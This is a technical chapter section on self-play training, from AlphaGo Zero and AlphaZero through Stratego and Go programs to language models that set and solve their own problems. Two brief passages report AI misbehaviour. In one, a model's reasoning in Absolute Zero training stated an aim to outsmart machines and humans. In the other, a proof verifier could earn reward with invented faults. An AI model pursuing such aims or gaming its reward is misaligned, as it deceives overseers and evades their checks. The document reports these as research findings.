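### From self-play games to a new network

In each round, the best network so far plays 25,000 games against itself. For the first 30 moves of a game, *τ* is 1 and the program draws its move at random from *π*, so the games differ. After that, it plays the move its search visited most. At the start of each search, the program also mixes random noise into the network's probabilities, with a weight of 25%, so that any legal move might be tried.

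Meanwhile, other computers train the network on batches of 2,048 positions drawn from the latest 500,000 games. After every 1,000 updates, the new network plays 400 games against the current best. It takes over generating games only if it wins more than 55% of them. The program resigns clearly lost games to save time. It plays 10% of games to the end anyway to check that it does not resign too early, and sets the resignation threshold so that fewer than 5% of the resigned games were winnable.

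Silver and colleagues report that the program's strength rose smoothly, without the cycling that can occur when a system trains against itself. After three hours it played like a beginner, greedily capturing stones. After 19 hours it could handle territory and the survival of groups. It learned ladders surprisingly late, though human beginners study these long capturing sequences in their first lessons.

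### How strong AlphaGo Zero became

DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero twice, each time from random parameters. The network in the second run had twice as many residual blocks, the groups of layers that make up its main part.

| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Training time | About 3 days | About 40 days |
| Residual blocks | 20 | 40 |
| Self-play games | 4.9 million | 29 million |
| Network updates | 700,000 | 3.1 million |
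| Match result | 100–0 against AlphaGo Lee | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master |

AlphaGo Lee beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one in 2016. When DeepMind matched AlphaGo Zero against AlphaGo Lee, each program had two hours, as in the games against Lee Sedol. AlphaGo Zero ran on one machine with four TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, while AlphaGo Lee ran on 48 TPUs spread over many machines. AlphaGo Master, which had won 60 online games against top professionals without a loss, used the same learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games and hand-designed features.

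Training took much more hardware than playing. The network's updates ran on 64 graphics processors. DeepMind's paper leaves out the hardware that generated the games, but *AlphaGo Zero*, an analysis on the blog Modern Descartes, estimates it at about 2,000 TPUs. The estimate multiplies 5 million games by 250 moves per game and 0.4 seconds per move, which gives 500 million seconds of computation to fit into three days. It assumes that each search occupied one TPU, so the real number could be quite different.

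The 100–0 result does not show how much of the improvement came from self-play. In *AlphaGo Zero*, DeepMind's announcement of the program, Silver and Hassabis (2017) gave most of the credit to the new algorithm. But the network was also new. Silver and colleagues trained several network designs on the same set of games. Replacing AlphaGo Lee's type of layers with residual blocks added over 600 Elo points (a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games). Merging the separate networks for moves and results into one added about 600 more.

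Another of their experiments isolates the effect of self-play better. They trained the same network design to imitate human games from an online server. Within 24 hours, self-play produced a stronger player than this imitator, although its network was worse at predicting human moves. On a collection of professional games, the imitator's first choice matched the human move 54.3% of the time, compared with 49.0% for the network from the three-day self-play run. The imitator learned from amateurs, so self-play might have had a smaller advantage over a network trained on the best possible human data. The results suggest that self-play made the program stronger while moving it away from human habits.

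The search remained necessary after training. At five seconds per move, the 40-day network had an Elo rating of 3,055 when it just played its most probable move, and 5,185 with the search. These ratings take into account games against earlier programs and the matches against human champions. Ratings based only on the program's games against its own earlier versions would have exaggerated its progress.

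### AlphaZero in chess, shogi and Go

DeepMind's next program, AlphaZero, learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. In *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues used one network design and almost the same settings for all three games. Chess and shogi can end in a draw, so *z* can also be 0. Unlike its predecessor, AlphaZero did not use the symmetries of the Go board to multiply its training data. It also dropped the 55% test and always played with the latest network.

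Training used 5,000 TPUs to generate games and 16 newer ones to update the network. In the matches, the programs had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move.

| Game | Training time | Opponent | AlphaZero's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion | 155 wins, 839 draws and 6 losses |
| Shogi | 12 hours | Elmo, the 2017 computer champion | Won 91.2% of games |
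| Go | 13 days | AlphaGo Zero from the three-day run | Won 61% of games |

These conditions were more demanding than those of the first announcement. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) had reported 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses against Stockfish, but in only 100 games and with a fixed minute per move. The paper also reported 44 million training games for chess and 24 million for shogi.

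AlphaZero and Stockfish each had 44 ordinary processor cores, but AlphaZero also had four TPUs, which Stockfish could not have used. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million, yet it still won the match with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. Its network probably made up for the smaller search by directing the search to better moves.

AlphaZero's training program is general, but each game needed its own network. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

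### What humans still supplied

AlphaZero learned without human games, but its builders supplied much else, including a perfect copy of the rules. The program used the rules to list the legal moves, generate the positions in its search and score finished games. This is a large advantage, because the program can compute exactly what position follows any move it tries in the search.

People also designed the encoding of the board. For chess, the input is a stack of 119 grids of 8 × 8 squares. Most mark where each type of piece stood over the last eight turns, and the rest record facts such as castling rights. The output covers 4,672 possible moves, arranged by starting square and direction. The output format seems to have mattered little, because when Silver and colleagues used a plain list of moves instead, training was slightly slower but the final strength was almost the same.

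The builders took the network design from image recognition, and it suits grid-shaped boards. They also chose the search method, the loss and the amount of noise. For AlphaGo Zero, they tuned the search settings with a separate optimisation program.

AlphaZero's developers did not supply piece values, openings or a list of what makes a position good. Samuel had given his checkers program such a list, and people who understand chess also designed the features in the version of Stockfish that AlphaZero beat. Each feature, such as king safety or pawn structure, has a weight that a programmer can look up. AlphaZero's parameters are not labeled with features like these, and they would not be if the same network had been trained on human games. Researchers did later find traces of some human concepts in AlphaZero's network.

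### Self-play with hidden information

In chess and Go, both players can see the whole position. In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag, and a piece's rank stays hidden until it fights. To build Ataraxos, a Stratego program, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025, *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*) had to change AlphaGo Zero's method in two ways.

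One change is that a move's value can depend on how often the player makes it. A player may scare off a stronger piece by boldly advancing a weak one, but this bluff works only if the player's strong pieces often advance the same way. Training that keeps raising the probability of the currently best move would make the bluff increasingly frequent until the opponent, a copy of the same policy, learned to attack every advancing piece. Bluffing would then lose, and training would make it less frequent again. A good policy therefore has to keep several moves in the right proportions, as in rock-paper-scissors.

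The search must also change, because it cannot start from the true position, which the player does not know. Successful poker programs dealt with this by reasoning over all the hands an opponent might hold. Texas hold'em has 1,326 possible hands, but Stratego has over 10³³ possible piece arrangements.

Ataraxos trains without search. One network arranges the pieces and another chooses the moves, and both learn by playing against themselves. Updates make a choice more probable if it led to a better result than the program predicted. A penalty pulls the choices back toward randomness, which damps swings in strategy. The penalty and the updates start large and shrink as play improves. When Sokota and colleagues reduced the penalty too quickly, the program improved fast at first, but its play lost variety. It then learned little more and was often easy to exploit.

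After self-play, Ataraxos's developers trained a third network to predict the opponent's hidden pieces. Self-play games provide the correct answers, because the computer records both sides' pieces. In a real game, Ataraxos uses this network to generate possible arrangements of the hidden pieces, then plays out each candidate move under them. It averages the estimated results, makes one more small update to its move probabilities, and picks a move at random according to the updated probabilities. The version used in matches ran 1,000 playouts, each up to 40 moves deep, in about 1.3 seconds per move.

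The search raised Ataraxos's rating from 2,095 to 2,218, a much smaller gain than in AlphaGo Zero, although the two rating scales are not directly comparable. A penalty kept the search close to the original policy. Without it, the rating dropped to 1,733, because the playouts simulate an opponent who plays like Ataraxos, and the search began to exploit habits that other opponents do not have.

In 2025, Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. It won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. The test was harder than most because Niemeijer could learn from game to game and knew that the program would not adapt to him. He also earned money for each win or draw, which gave him a reason to look for weaknesses. Still, twenty games against one player leave some doubt about whether the program has exploitable weaknesses. Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 demonstration games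 at that year's world championship.

Training took a week on 16 H100 graphics processors, plus four more days on four of them for the guessing network, and cost less than $8,000. DeepNash, DeepMind's 2022 Stratego program, cost an estimated $3 million to $4.5 million to train and did not reach the level of the best humans. The two programs never played each other, because DeepMind said DeepNash's code no longer worked.

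Self-play can work even without search in some games with hidden information. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a network to play an online strategy game with rewards only for winning and losing. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, it beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

Hidden information also makes a single move harder to explain. People who played Ataraxos found its pieces hard to read and thought some of its bluffs too risky. A Go player can justify a move by showing the continuation. Justifying a bluff also requires knowing how often the program would have made the same move with other pieces, which nobody can see on the board. This difficulty comes from the game and would exist without self-play or a neural network.

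## How language models train on problems they set themselves

A game program can practice indefinitely by playing itself, because each game brings new positions and the rules decide who won. Language models have no comparable source of practice. They start with pretraining, in which a network learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing. Developers often then add reinforcement learning on problems with known answers, where a program rewards the model if its answer matches the correct one. Someone has to collect those problems and answers. In a proposer-solver loop, the model writes its own problems, but developers then need a way to check its answers.

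### Python as the source of answers

In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one language model both sets and solves problems, and Python supplies the correct answers. Suppose the model, as proposer, writes a program that adds up the even numbers in a list, along with the list 3, 4, 7, 10. Python runs the program and returns 14. The same model, as solver, then sees the program and the list and has to work out the result without running anything. It earns a reward if it answers 14. Because Python computes the answer, the model can set problems that it cannot reliably solve.

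Programs, inputs and results can also make two other kinds of problem. In one, the solver sees the program and the result and must find an input that produces that result. Several inputs may work, so Python runs the program on the solver's answer and checks whether the result matches. In the other, the solver sees some inputs with their results, plus a short description, and must write the program. Python also tests this program on inputs the solver has not seen, so a program that merely lists the known cases fails.

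A filter keeps broken problems out of training. A program has to run without errors, avoid certain packages that could damage the system, and return the same result when Python runs it twice. To keep the problems varied, each request to the model includes a few earlier ones and an instruction to write something different. The collection started with a single program, which returns its input unchanged.

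Python checks the answers but not the reasoning behind them. Zhao and colleagues flagged a safety concern when they trained Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, and its reasoning once included an aim to outsmart "intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". We can't tell from one example whether the training loop produced the remark or the model picked it up in pretraining.

### What the proposer earns

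The proposer's reward depends on how often the solver succeeds. If *s* is the share of attempts that are correct, then

*r*_propose = 0 if *s* = 0 or *s* = 1, and 1 − *s* otherwise.

Suppose the solver makes eight attempts. If none is correct, the proposer earns 0, because the problem may be impossible. If all eight are correct, it also earns 0, because the solver has nothing left to learn from the problem. If two are correct, *s* is 0.25 and the proposer earns 0.75.

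Zhao and colleagues write that problems of moderate difficulty earn the most. That is not quite true for a single set of attempts, since one success in eight pays 0.875. But a problem that hard often produces no successes at all. If the solver's chance of success on each attempt is *q*, the proposer's average reward is

(1 − *q*) − (1 − *q*)⁸.

The first term is the average share of failures, and the second takes away the reward for sets where every attempt fails. The result is 0.29 for *q* = 0.05, 0.50 for *q* = 0.5 and 0.10 for *q* = 0.9. It peaks at 0.65 when *q* is about 0.26, so with eight attempts the proposer's reward is highest for problems the solver gets right about a quarter of the time.

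Other systems, including *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) and *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), give the highest reward to problems on which the solver's attempts split evenly between success and failure. They do so because of how the solver learns. In SPICE, training compares each attempt's reward with the average for the same problem. If two of eight attempts are correct, the average is 0.25, so training reinforces each correct attempt with a weight of 0.75 and discourages each wrong one with a weight of 0.25. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, every weight is 0 and the solver learns nothing. The weights are largest overall when four attempts are correct. Their squares then add up to 2, compared with 1.5 when two are correct.

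R-Zero's formula is 1 − 2|*s* − ½|, where *s* is the share of answers that agree with the most common answer. SPICE uses a bell-shaped curve that peaks when the variance of the results is 0.25, which happens when the results split evenly.

| Successes in eight attempts | Absolute Zero | R-Zero (answers that agree) | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Cannot occur | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
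| 2 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.82 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |

Liu and colleagues tried these rewards in their own system, starting from Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with 4 billion parameters that has only been pretrained. The average test score was 40.7 with Absolute Zero's reward, 43.6 with R-Zero's and 44.9 with their own. This supports aiming for an even split, though the 1.3-point difference between the last two could be due to chance.

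A model may gain more from solving problems it wrote than from being trained to write better ones. In an experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model, Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver role, while the same model wrote the problems but received no reward for them. The average score rose from 39.8 to 45.4, compared with 46.8 when they trained both roles. About four fifths of the gain therefore came from practice on self-written problems, and one fifth from learning to write better ones.

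As in game self-play, training scores are a poor guide to progress. The system in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) alternates five updates of the proposer with ten of the solver. The solver's accuracy drops sharply each time it gets new problems from the improved proposer. Developers therefore measure progress on separate tests that people wrote.

### Majority votes and documents

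Python can only check problems that can be written as code, but R-Zero needs no outside checker. It starts with two copies of one language model and trains one as the proposer and the other as the solver. The proposer writes 8,000 mathematics questions, the solver answers each one ten times, and the most common answer is treated as correct. A question is kept only if between three and seven of the ten answers match it. The proposer's reward includes a penalty for similarly worded questions, to discourage repetition.

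If six of ten answers are 42, training makes 42 more likely whether or not it is correct. AlphaGo Zero's search can reinforce mistakes too, but the final score of the game eventually corrects them. R-Zero's reward is not grounded, meaning it depends only on the model's own answers. R-Zero raised test scores in the first few rounds, and training the proposer helped. On seven mathematics tests, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 42.57 before training, 45.01 after practice on an untrained proposer's questions, and 49.93 with the full method. (The paper's abstract gives a smaller gain, 6.49 points.) But when Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero for ten rounds in *Questioning the Questions*, they ended with a model that scored 11.57 points lower than before training.

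SPICE takes its answers from documents. The proposer reads a passage from a collection of 20,000 and writes a question and an answer from the passage. The solver, which is the same model, answers without seeing the passage. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the proposer was given a text about the solar system. Early in training, it asked for the diameter of the Moon, which the text states. Later, it used the same text to invent a planet whose moon exactly covers its star during an eclipse, and asked how far away the star was. The answer matched the distance from the Earth to the Sun given in the text.

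SPICE raised the average score on eleven tests of mathematics and general reasoning from 35.8 to 44.9 for Qwen3-4B-Base, and from 43.0 to 48.7 for the 8-billion-parameter version. Liu and colleagues also ran R-Zero and Absolute Zero under the same conditions. R-Zero reached 39.5 and 46.3, and Absolute Zero reached 40.7 and 46.5. In a separate comparison using the smaller model, SPICE reached 43.9 with documents and 40.7 without them.

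Both the proposer and the solver improved during SPICE training. When Liu and colleagues froze an early solver and gave it questions from successively later proposers, its success rate fell from 55% to 35%. When they froze an early proposer instead, later solvers answered 85% of its questions correctly, up from 55%.

Documents are a weaker check than running Python code. The model itself decides what the passage implies, so it can misread the text or pair a question with the wrong answer. The documents make such errors less likely because the answer has to come from something a person wrote.

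### A proof checker and a guide

A program can completely check a mathematical proof written in a formal language such as Lean, which requires every step to follow from stated rules. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (April 2026), Bailey, Wen and colleagues used Lean in a system called Self-Guided Self-Play. They aimed to prove as many as possible of 3,323 theorems, which range from school to undergraduate mathematics. They started with DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model already trained to write Lean proofs.

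In each round, the proposer sees every theorem that the solver has not yet proved and writes a simpler, related one. The solver makes eight attempts at each original and each new theorem, and Lean checks them. The proposer's reward for a new theorem is the product of two numbers:

*R* = *R*_solve × *R*_guide.

*R*_solve is 0 if every attempt fails or if the theorem is among the easiest 30% of the batch. Otherwise, it is the share of attempts that failed. *R*_guide is a score for the new theorem's relevance to the original and its clarity. It comes from a third copy of the model, the Guide, which does not learn during the loop.

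Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but not that the theorem is worth proving. Bailey and colleagues tested a proposer that saw no target theorem and got no score from the Guide. It still produced plenty of suitably difficult problems, but a solver that practised on them proved no more of the original theorems than one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning.

The solver proved more theorems with the full method than with reinforcement learning on the original theorems alone, and curves fitted to the results predict that it would prove a 7% higher share in the long run. The Guide accounts for a fairly small part of the improvement. The predicted share was 67.1% with the Guide and 65.5% without it, and randomly leaving out half of the data points changed the prediction by 1.1%. Most of the benefit seems to come from giving the proposer a target. The solver did worse with a frozen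 proposer than with one that kept training, because it soon learned to solve the kinds of problem the frozen proposer wrote.

People's judgement also entered the loop through the Guide's instructions. During a long test run, Bailey and colleagues looked at the generated theorems, identified flaws and told the Guide to give low scores to theorems with those flaws.

After 200 rounds, the 7-billion-parameter solver had proved more of the theorems than a related 671-billion-parameter model proved in four attempts at each. But the smaller model made 1,600 attempts at each theorem, eight per round, and Bailey and colleagues counted a theorem as proved if any attempt succeeded.

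### A verifier that is itself checked

Most mathematicians write proofs in ordinary language, which Lean cannot check. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to grade such proofs. DeepSeekMath-V2's 17,503 training problems come from human contests, so it is not a proposer-solver system, but its evaluator learns along with its generator.

The verifier, which is the evaluator here, lists a proof's faults and gives it a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. At first, Shao and colleagues rewarded it for matching human experts' scores. The verifier could earn this reward by giving a bad proof the right score, even if the faults it listed were not real. They therefore trained another model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the listed faults are real and justify the score. Adding the meta-verifier's rating to the verifier's reward raised the average quality of the verifier's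 analyses, as the meta-verifier measured it, from 0.85 to 0.96. The verifier's scores remained as accurate as before.

The generator writes a proof and then an assessment of it. If both have the right format, its reward is

*R* = 0.76 × *R*_Y + 0.24 × *R*_Z,

where *R*_Y is the verifier's score for the proof and *R*_Z rates the accuracy of the generator's own assessment. A perfect proof with an accurate assessment earns 1. A worthless proof earns 0.24 if the generator describes its faults accurately and 0 if it claims that the proof is perfect. It therefore pays to find mistakes and admit them, and it pays more to fix them first.

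Better proofs contain subtler mistakes, so the verifier needs new training examples too. In the last two rounds, Shao and colleagues produced these without human graders. The verifier analysed each proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked any faults the verifier reported. A proof got full marks if none of the reported faults were confirmed. In spot checks, the marks agreed well with experts' judgments, but if both models overlooked a mistake, the flawed proof would enter the training data as correct.

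Human experts graded DeepSeekMath-V2's contest answers. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. For each problem, it started with 64 proofs, analysed each one 64 times and revised the best for up to 16 rounds. On another set of 91 problems, it outscored GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with a single attempt at each proof, but that comparison is less convincing because its own verifier did the grading.

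The table lists the main result for each system. The tests and starting models differ, so the rows do not rank the methods.

| System | What checks the answer | Result | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | Python | 50.4 on nine coding and mathematics tests | 40.2 before training (Qwen2.5-7B-Coder) |
| R-Zero | A majority of the solver's answers | 49.93 on seven mathematics tests | 42.57 before training (Qwen3-4B-Base) |
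| SPICE | An answer taken from a document | 44.9 on eleven mathematics and reasoning tests | 35.8 before training (Qwen3-4B-Base) |
| Self-Guided Self-Play | Lean | 67.1% of theorems proved, as a long-run estimate | 7% lower with reinforcement learning alone |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | A verifier, checked by a meta-verifier | 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam | 90 points, the best human score |

### Starting with two untrained networks

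All of these systems start with a pretrained model, which contains a great deal of human knowledge. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, September 2026) instead starts with two networks with random parameters. One, the generator, writes computer programs, and the other, the learner, is trained to predict the programs' output. Neither trains on text, images or other natural data.

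The programs run on a simulated universal Turing machine, which can carry out any computation if it has enough time and memory. Its language has eight basic instructions, such as moving along a tape or changing the number stored there, and ten shortcuts. Every sequence of instructions is a valid program. Each program outputs a series of bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255, and the learner predicts each byte from the ones before it. Computers also store text, pictures and sound as bytes, so the same learner can try to predict any kind of file.

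Cowsik and colleagues first considered rewarding the generator for output that the learner found hard to predict. The trouble is that random bytes are as hard to predict as possible and teach nothing. They chose a reward based on learning progress instead:

*r* = |⟨∇*L*(*y*; *θ*_e), *P*_e ⊙ (*θ*_⌊e/2⌋ − *θ*_e)⟩|.

Here *θ*_e is the learner's parameters in round *e*, and *θ*_⌊e/2⌋ is its parameters halfway through the training so far. Their difference is the learner's recent change. ∇*L* is the gradient of its prediction loss on the program's output *y*. *P*_e gives each parameter a scaling factor based on the step size that training currently uses for it. The formula multiplies these three values for each parameter, adds up the products and takes the absolute value of the sum.

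Suppose the learner has only two parameters, the scaling is 1 for both, and since the halfway point the first has moved by 0.3 while the second has not moved. A program whose loss changes by 2 per unit of the first parameter scores 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. A program whose loss depends only on the second parameter scores zero, because the learner has not been changing that parameter. A program that the learner has already mastered also scores almost nothing, since its loss hardly responds to either parameter. The formula is meant to favour programs that build on what the learner has recently learned. Cowsik and colleagues chose it after trying several others on a small scale, so its success is partly an empirical finding.

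In each round, the learner trains on the output of new programs, altered versions of successful programs, and programs from earlier rounds. Training also makes the generator more likely to write programs that earn rewards, while a penalty keeps it from moving too far from its original, nearly random way of choosing instructions.

Cowsik and colleagues then tested the learner on natural data, including text, images, speech, melodies and DNA. Its predictions improved steadily as they used more computation, roughly following the curve

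*L*(*C*) = *E* + *A* × *C*^(−*α*),

where *C* is the amount of computation, *E* is the lowest loss the curve can reach, and *A* and *α* set how far and how fast it falls. To find out whether the trained generator mattered, they trained other learners on random programs in the same language. These learners improved much more slowly, so the variety of possible programs was not enough by itself.

One reason may be that the generator found useful patterns sooner. Cowsik and colleagues searched the outputs for familiar mathematical sequences whose numbers wrap around to 0 after 255.

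| Sequence | Example from the generator | First round in which it appeared | Expected first round with random programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 0 | About 105 |
| Geometric | 1, 3, 9, 27, 81 | 256 | Over 53,000 |
| Fibonacci | 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 | 512 | Over 53,000 |
| Quadratic | 9, 25, 59, 111 | 512 | Over 53,000 |
| Cubic | 0, 254, 236, 74 | 512 | Over 53,000 |

Only the arithmetic sequences turned up in a sample of 1.64 × 10⁸ random programs. The generator also produced one of these in round 0, before it had learned anything, so that was luck. The other four patterns are better evidence that training directed the search. Their appearance does not prove that they helped the learner predict text or music, a question Cowsik and colleagues leave for future work. The table also covers only patterns that people already knew to look for.

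In another experiment, Cowsik and colleagues measured the generator's progress more directly by collecting programs from shorter and longer stretches of its training and using each collection to train new, small learners. The longer the stretch, the better the new learners predicted text, audio and images.

The original learner could also learn a rule from examples without any change to its parameters. After seeing enough examples, it reversed strings and recalled paired items with nearly 100% accuracy, and it learned to add numbers. Learners trained on random programs showed little of this ability.

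Hand-designed training data still worked better when it suited the task. Cowsik and colleagues also trained learners on artificial languages with nested grammatical rules, and these learners were better at predicting text and computer code but worse on images, music, audio and speech.

All the models had fewer than 25 million parameters, so the improvement may not continue in current language models, which have billions. The training was also not completely independent of natural data, because Cowsik and colleagues chose settings such as the learning rate by checking which ones gave the best predictions on web text and DNA. These data never changed the networks' parameters directly. Such a loop also cannot discover facts that do not follow from computation, such as the capital of France, however long it runs.

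### New ability or existing knowledge?

A model can score higher after training without having learned anything new. It may have become more likely to use what it learned in pretraining, or just better at giving answers in the expected format.

Differences in researchers' scores for the same starting model show how large the second effect could be. Huang and colleagues measured Qwen3-4B-Base's average on seven mathematics tests as 42.57 before R-Zero training and 49.93 after it. On the same tests, Li and colleagues measured 46.17 before training and 49.10 at R-Zero's best round. The final scores are close, but the apparent gain shrinks from 7.4 points to 2.9. The starting scores differ more on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, where Huang and colleagues measured 87.79 and Liu and colleagues measured 72.6 for the same untrained model. The instructions, grading or other test conditions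 must explain most of that gap. Part of what training adds may therefore be the ability to do well under unfavourable test conditions.

Absolute Zero's results also suggest that pretraining matters. Its average gain was 13.2 points for a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen's coding model, 10.2 for the 7-billion version and 5.7 for the 3-billion version, but only 3.2 for Llama-3.1-8B. Llama gained only slightly more, 4.5 points, from ordinary reinforcement learning on problems that people had collected, so the limit was probably its starting ability, not the quality of the problems it wrote. Training only on code also raised the 7-billion-parameter coding model's mathematics score from 23.9 to 39.1. The model had probably learned much of that mathematics earlier, because predicting the output of short programs seems unlikely to teach so much. These results do not rule out new learning, because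 a more capable model might also learn new things faster.

Self-Guided Self-Play provides better evidence of added ability. Ordinary reinforcement learning left 1,346 of the theorems unproved after 4 million generated proofs and theorems. When Bailey and colleagues had the model write its own stepping stones, the solver proved almost 10% of these after 8 million. That took twice as much computation, but the solver was already making steady progress on these theorems early in training. The starting model might still have found some of the proofs with enough attempts, but learning to find a proof that is otherwise almost out of reach is a real gain in ability.

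Cowsik and colleagues' learner is the clearest case of a proposer-solver loop creating ability, at least on a small scale. It had no pretraining, so everything it could do came from the loop, apart from the choice of settings. For pretrained models, the average test scores probably reflect both new ability and existing knowledge. Existing knowledge may well be the larger part in R-Zero's case, because its majority vote can only reward answers that the model already gives often.

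### What AI companies have published

Several AI companies have published research on these methods. Researchers at Meta built SPICE and researchers at Tencent worked on R-Zero, but both groups trained small open models with at most 8 billion parameters, not commercial chatbots. DeepSeek built DeepSeekMath-V2 on one of its own large models, using problems from human contests. Liu and colleagues describe the reasoning models OpenAI o1 and DeepSeek-R1 as products of reinforcement learning with checked answers, and note that this approach relies on problems people have collected.

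Google DeepMind's AlphaProof comes closer to using a proposer-solver loop with a commercial model. As Bailey and colleagues describe it, a version of Google's Gemini writes practice problems while AlphaProof trains on a difficult theorem. Gemini stays fixed, so only AlphaProof learns.

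## Why these loops improve quickly and what limits their speed

AlphaGo Zero started with random moves and, within 36 hours of training, overtook the program that had beaten Lee Sedol. Several things make such progress possible, and only some of them require an evaluator that learns.

### Cheap attempts, many at a time

No person has to label or judge the attempts. The original AlphaGo began with 28.4 million positions from 160,000 games between human experts, according to *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016). AlphaGo Zero's first run generated 4.9 million games in about three days. That is about 19 games a second, too many for anyone to review. At that rate, it played another 160,000 games every two hours and 20 minutes.

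A game lasted around 100 seconds, so roughly 1,900 games must have been running at once. Most of the speed came from this parallelism.

A professional plays far fewer games. Asia Business Daily's *Behind the Monumental 1,000 Wins Lies Hundreds of Defeats* gave the official record of Seo Bongsoo, a veteran Korean professional, as 1,753 wins and 1,039 losses at the time. AlphaGo Zero generated that many games in two and a half minutes. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* says Lee Sedol has probably played around 50,000 games in his life. That figure presumably includes practice games, and AlphaGo Zero generated as many in 44 minutes.

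But AlphaGo Zero learned much less from each game than people do, and it progressed quickly because its computation was fast. Assuming a steady rate of play, it had played about 200,000 games after three hours, four times Lee's lifetime total, and still played like a beginner. By the same estimate, it needed about 2.5 million games, 49 times Lee's total, to overtake AlphaGo Lee.

### Opponents that keep pace

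Any program that learns in a simulator improves faster when its attempts take little compute and run in parallel, with or without a second learning component. These attempts stop helping when the task becomes too easy, as when nearly all of Hillis's sorting networks passed his fixed tests. In self-play, the task gets harder because the opponent improves with the learner. *TerraZero* (2026) describes the same effect in driving simulations, where the surrounding traffic becomes more competent as the policy does, so nobody has to design harder situations.

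Self-play also produces training data from both sides. AlphaGo Zero searches before every move, whichever colour is playing, so a 250-move game yields 250 search results. Against an outside opponent, it would search only before its own moves and get about 125.

### Feedback that locates the mistake

A GAN's generator gets more information from each attempt than a game program does. For a colour image of 64 × 64 pixels, the discriminator's gradient shows how its rating would change with each of the 12,288 brightness values. Backpropagation computes all these slopes in a single pass back through the network. If the discriminator returned only a rating, measuring them would mean changing one value at a time and getting 12,288 more ratings. Programs that learn from rewards alone instead try varied actions and reinforce what works on average, which usually takes many more attempts.

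This advantage requires an evaluator whose rating changes smoothly, such as a neural network. The rules of Go only determine who won, and a program that checks answers may return only "right" or "wrong". Developers can still get more detailed feedback from such evaluators, which is part of the reason KataGo is efficient.

### How KataGo reduced the cost

KataGo starts from random play and uses no human games. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) compares it with ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of AlphaZero. ELF trained on 2,000 graphics processors (GPUs) for about two weeks, or 74 GPU-years. KataGo surpassed it after 19 days on about 27 GPUs of the same type, or 1.4 GPU-years, about a fiftieth of ELF's total. In three matches of 400 games, KataGo won between 60% and 64% of games against ELF.

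KataGo still played 4.2 million training games, almost as many as AlphaGo Zero in its first run, but each game took less computation and KataGo learned more from it. Wu measured the effect of each main change by leaving it out of a training run of about two days.

| Change | Approximate speed-up |
|---|---|
| Predicting the final score and who will own each point of the board | 1.65 |
| Adding network layers that summarise the whole board | 1.60 |
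| Supplying Go-specific information, such as ladders, and two small shortcuts | 1.55 |
| Searching thoroughly on only some moves | 1.37 |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | 1.30 |
| Forcing the search to try more moves, then removing the bad ones from the training target | 1.25 |

The largest gain came from more detailed feedback. If the program loses because it misjudged one corner, the result shows only that something went wrong in the game. If the network also predicts who owns each of the 361 points, its errors and the resulting corrections are concentrated in that corner. Wu suggests doing this whenever a result is made up of smaller parts that a network can predict.

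Searching thoroughly on only some moves helps balance the different requirements of the network's two outputs. The estimate of who will win requires data from many finished games, because each game provides only one result. The move probabilities require deep searches, because a shallow search seldom improves on the network's own proposal. KataGo therefore ran 600 simulations on a quarter of its moves and 100 on the rest, and trained only on the positions with a full search. This averaged 225 simulations per move, so it could finish eight games in the time it would take to finish three with 600 simulations on every move. (It later raised the two numbers to 1,000 and 200.) The best balance depends on the game, and *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) points out that chess may benefit more from additional searched positions than from additional finished games.

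The six speed-ups multiply to about 9.1, which leaves a factor of more than 5 unexplained. Wu thinks the short test runs underestimated some changes, whose effects were still growing, and that differences in engineering explain part of the rest. KataGo probably also saved computation by starting with a small network that took about a twenty-fourth as much computation to run as the final one. Its search schedule probably saved more relative to ELF than Wu's test showed, because the test compared it with fixed searches of at most 600 simulations, whereas ELF used 1,600.

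KataGo's further progress took much more computation. According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), KataGo surpassed ELF after 513 GPU-days of training, but its later networks had trained for the equivalent of over 15,000.

### Self-play for driving

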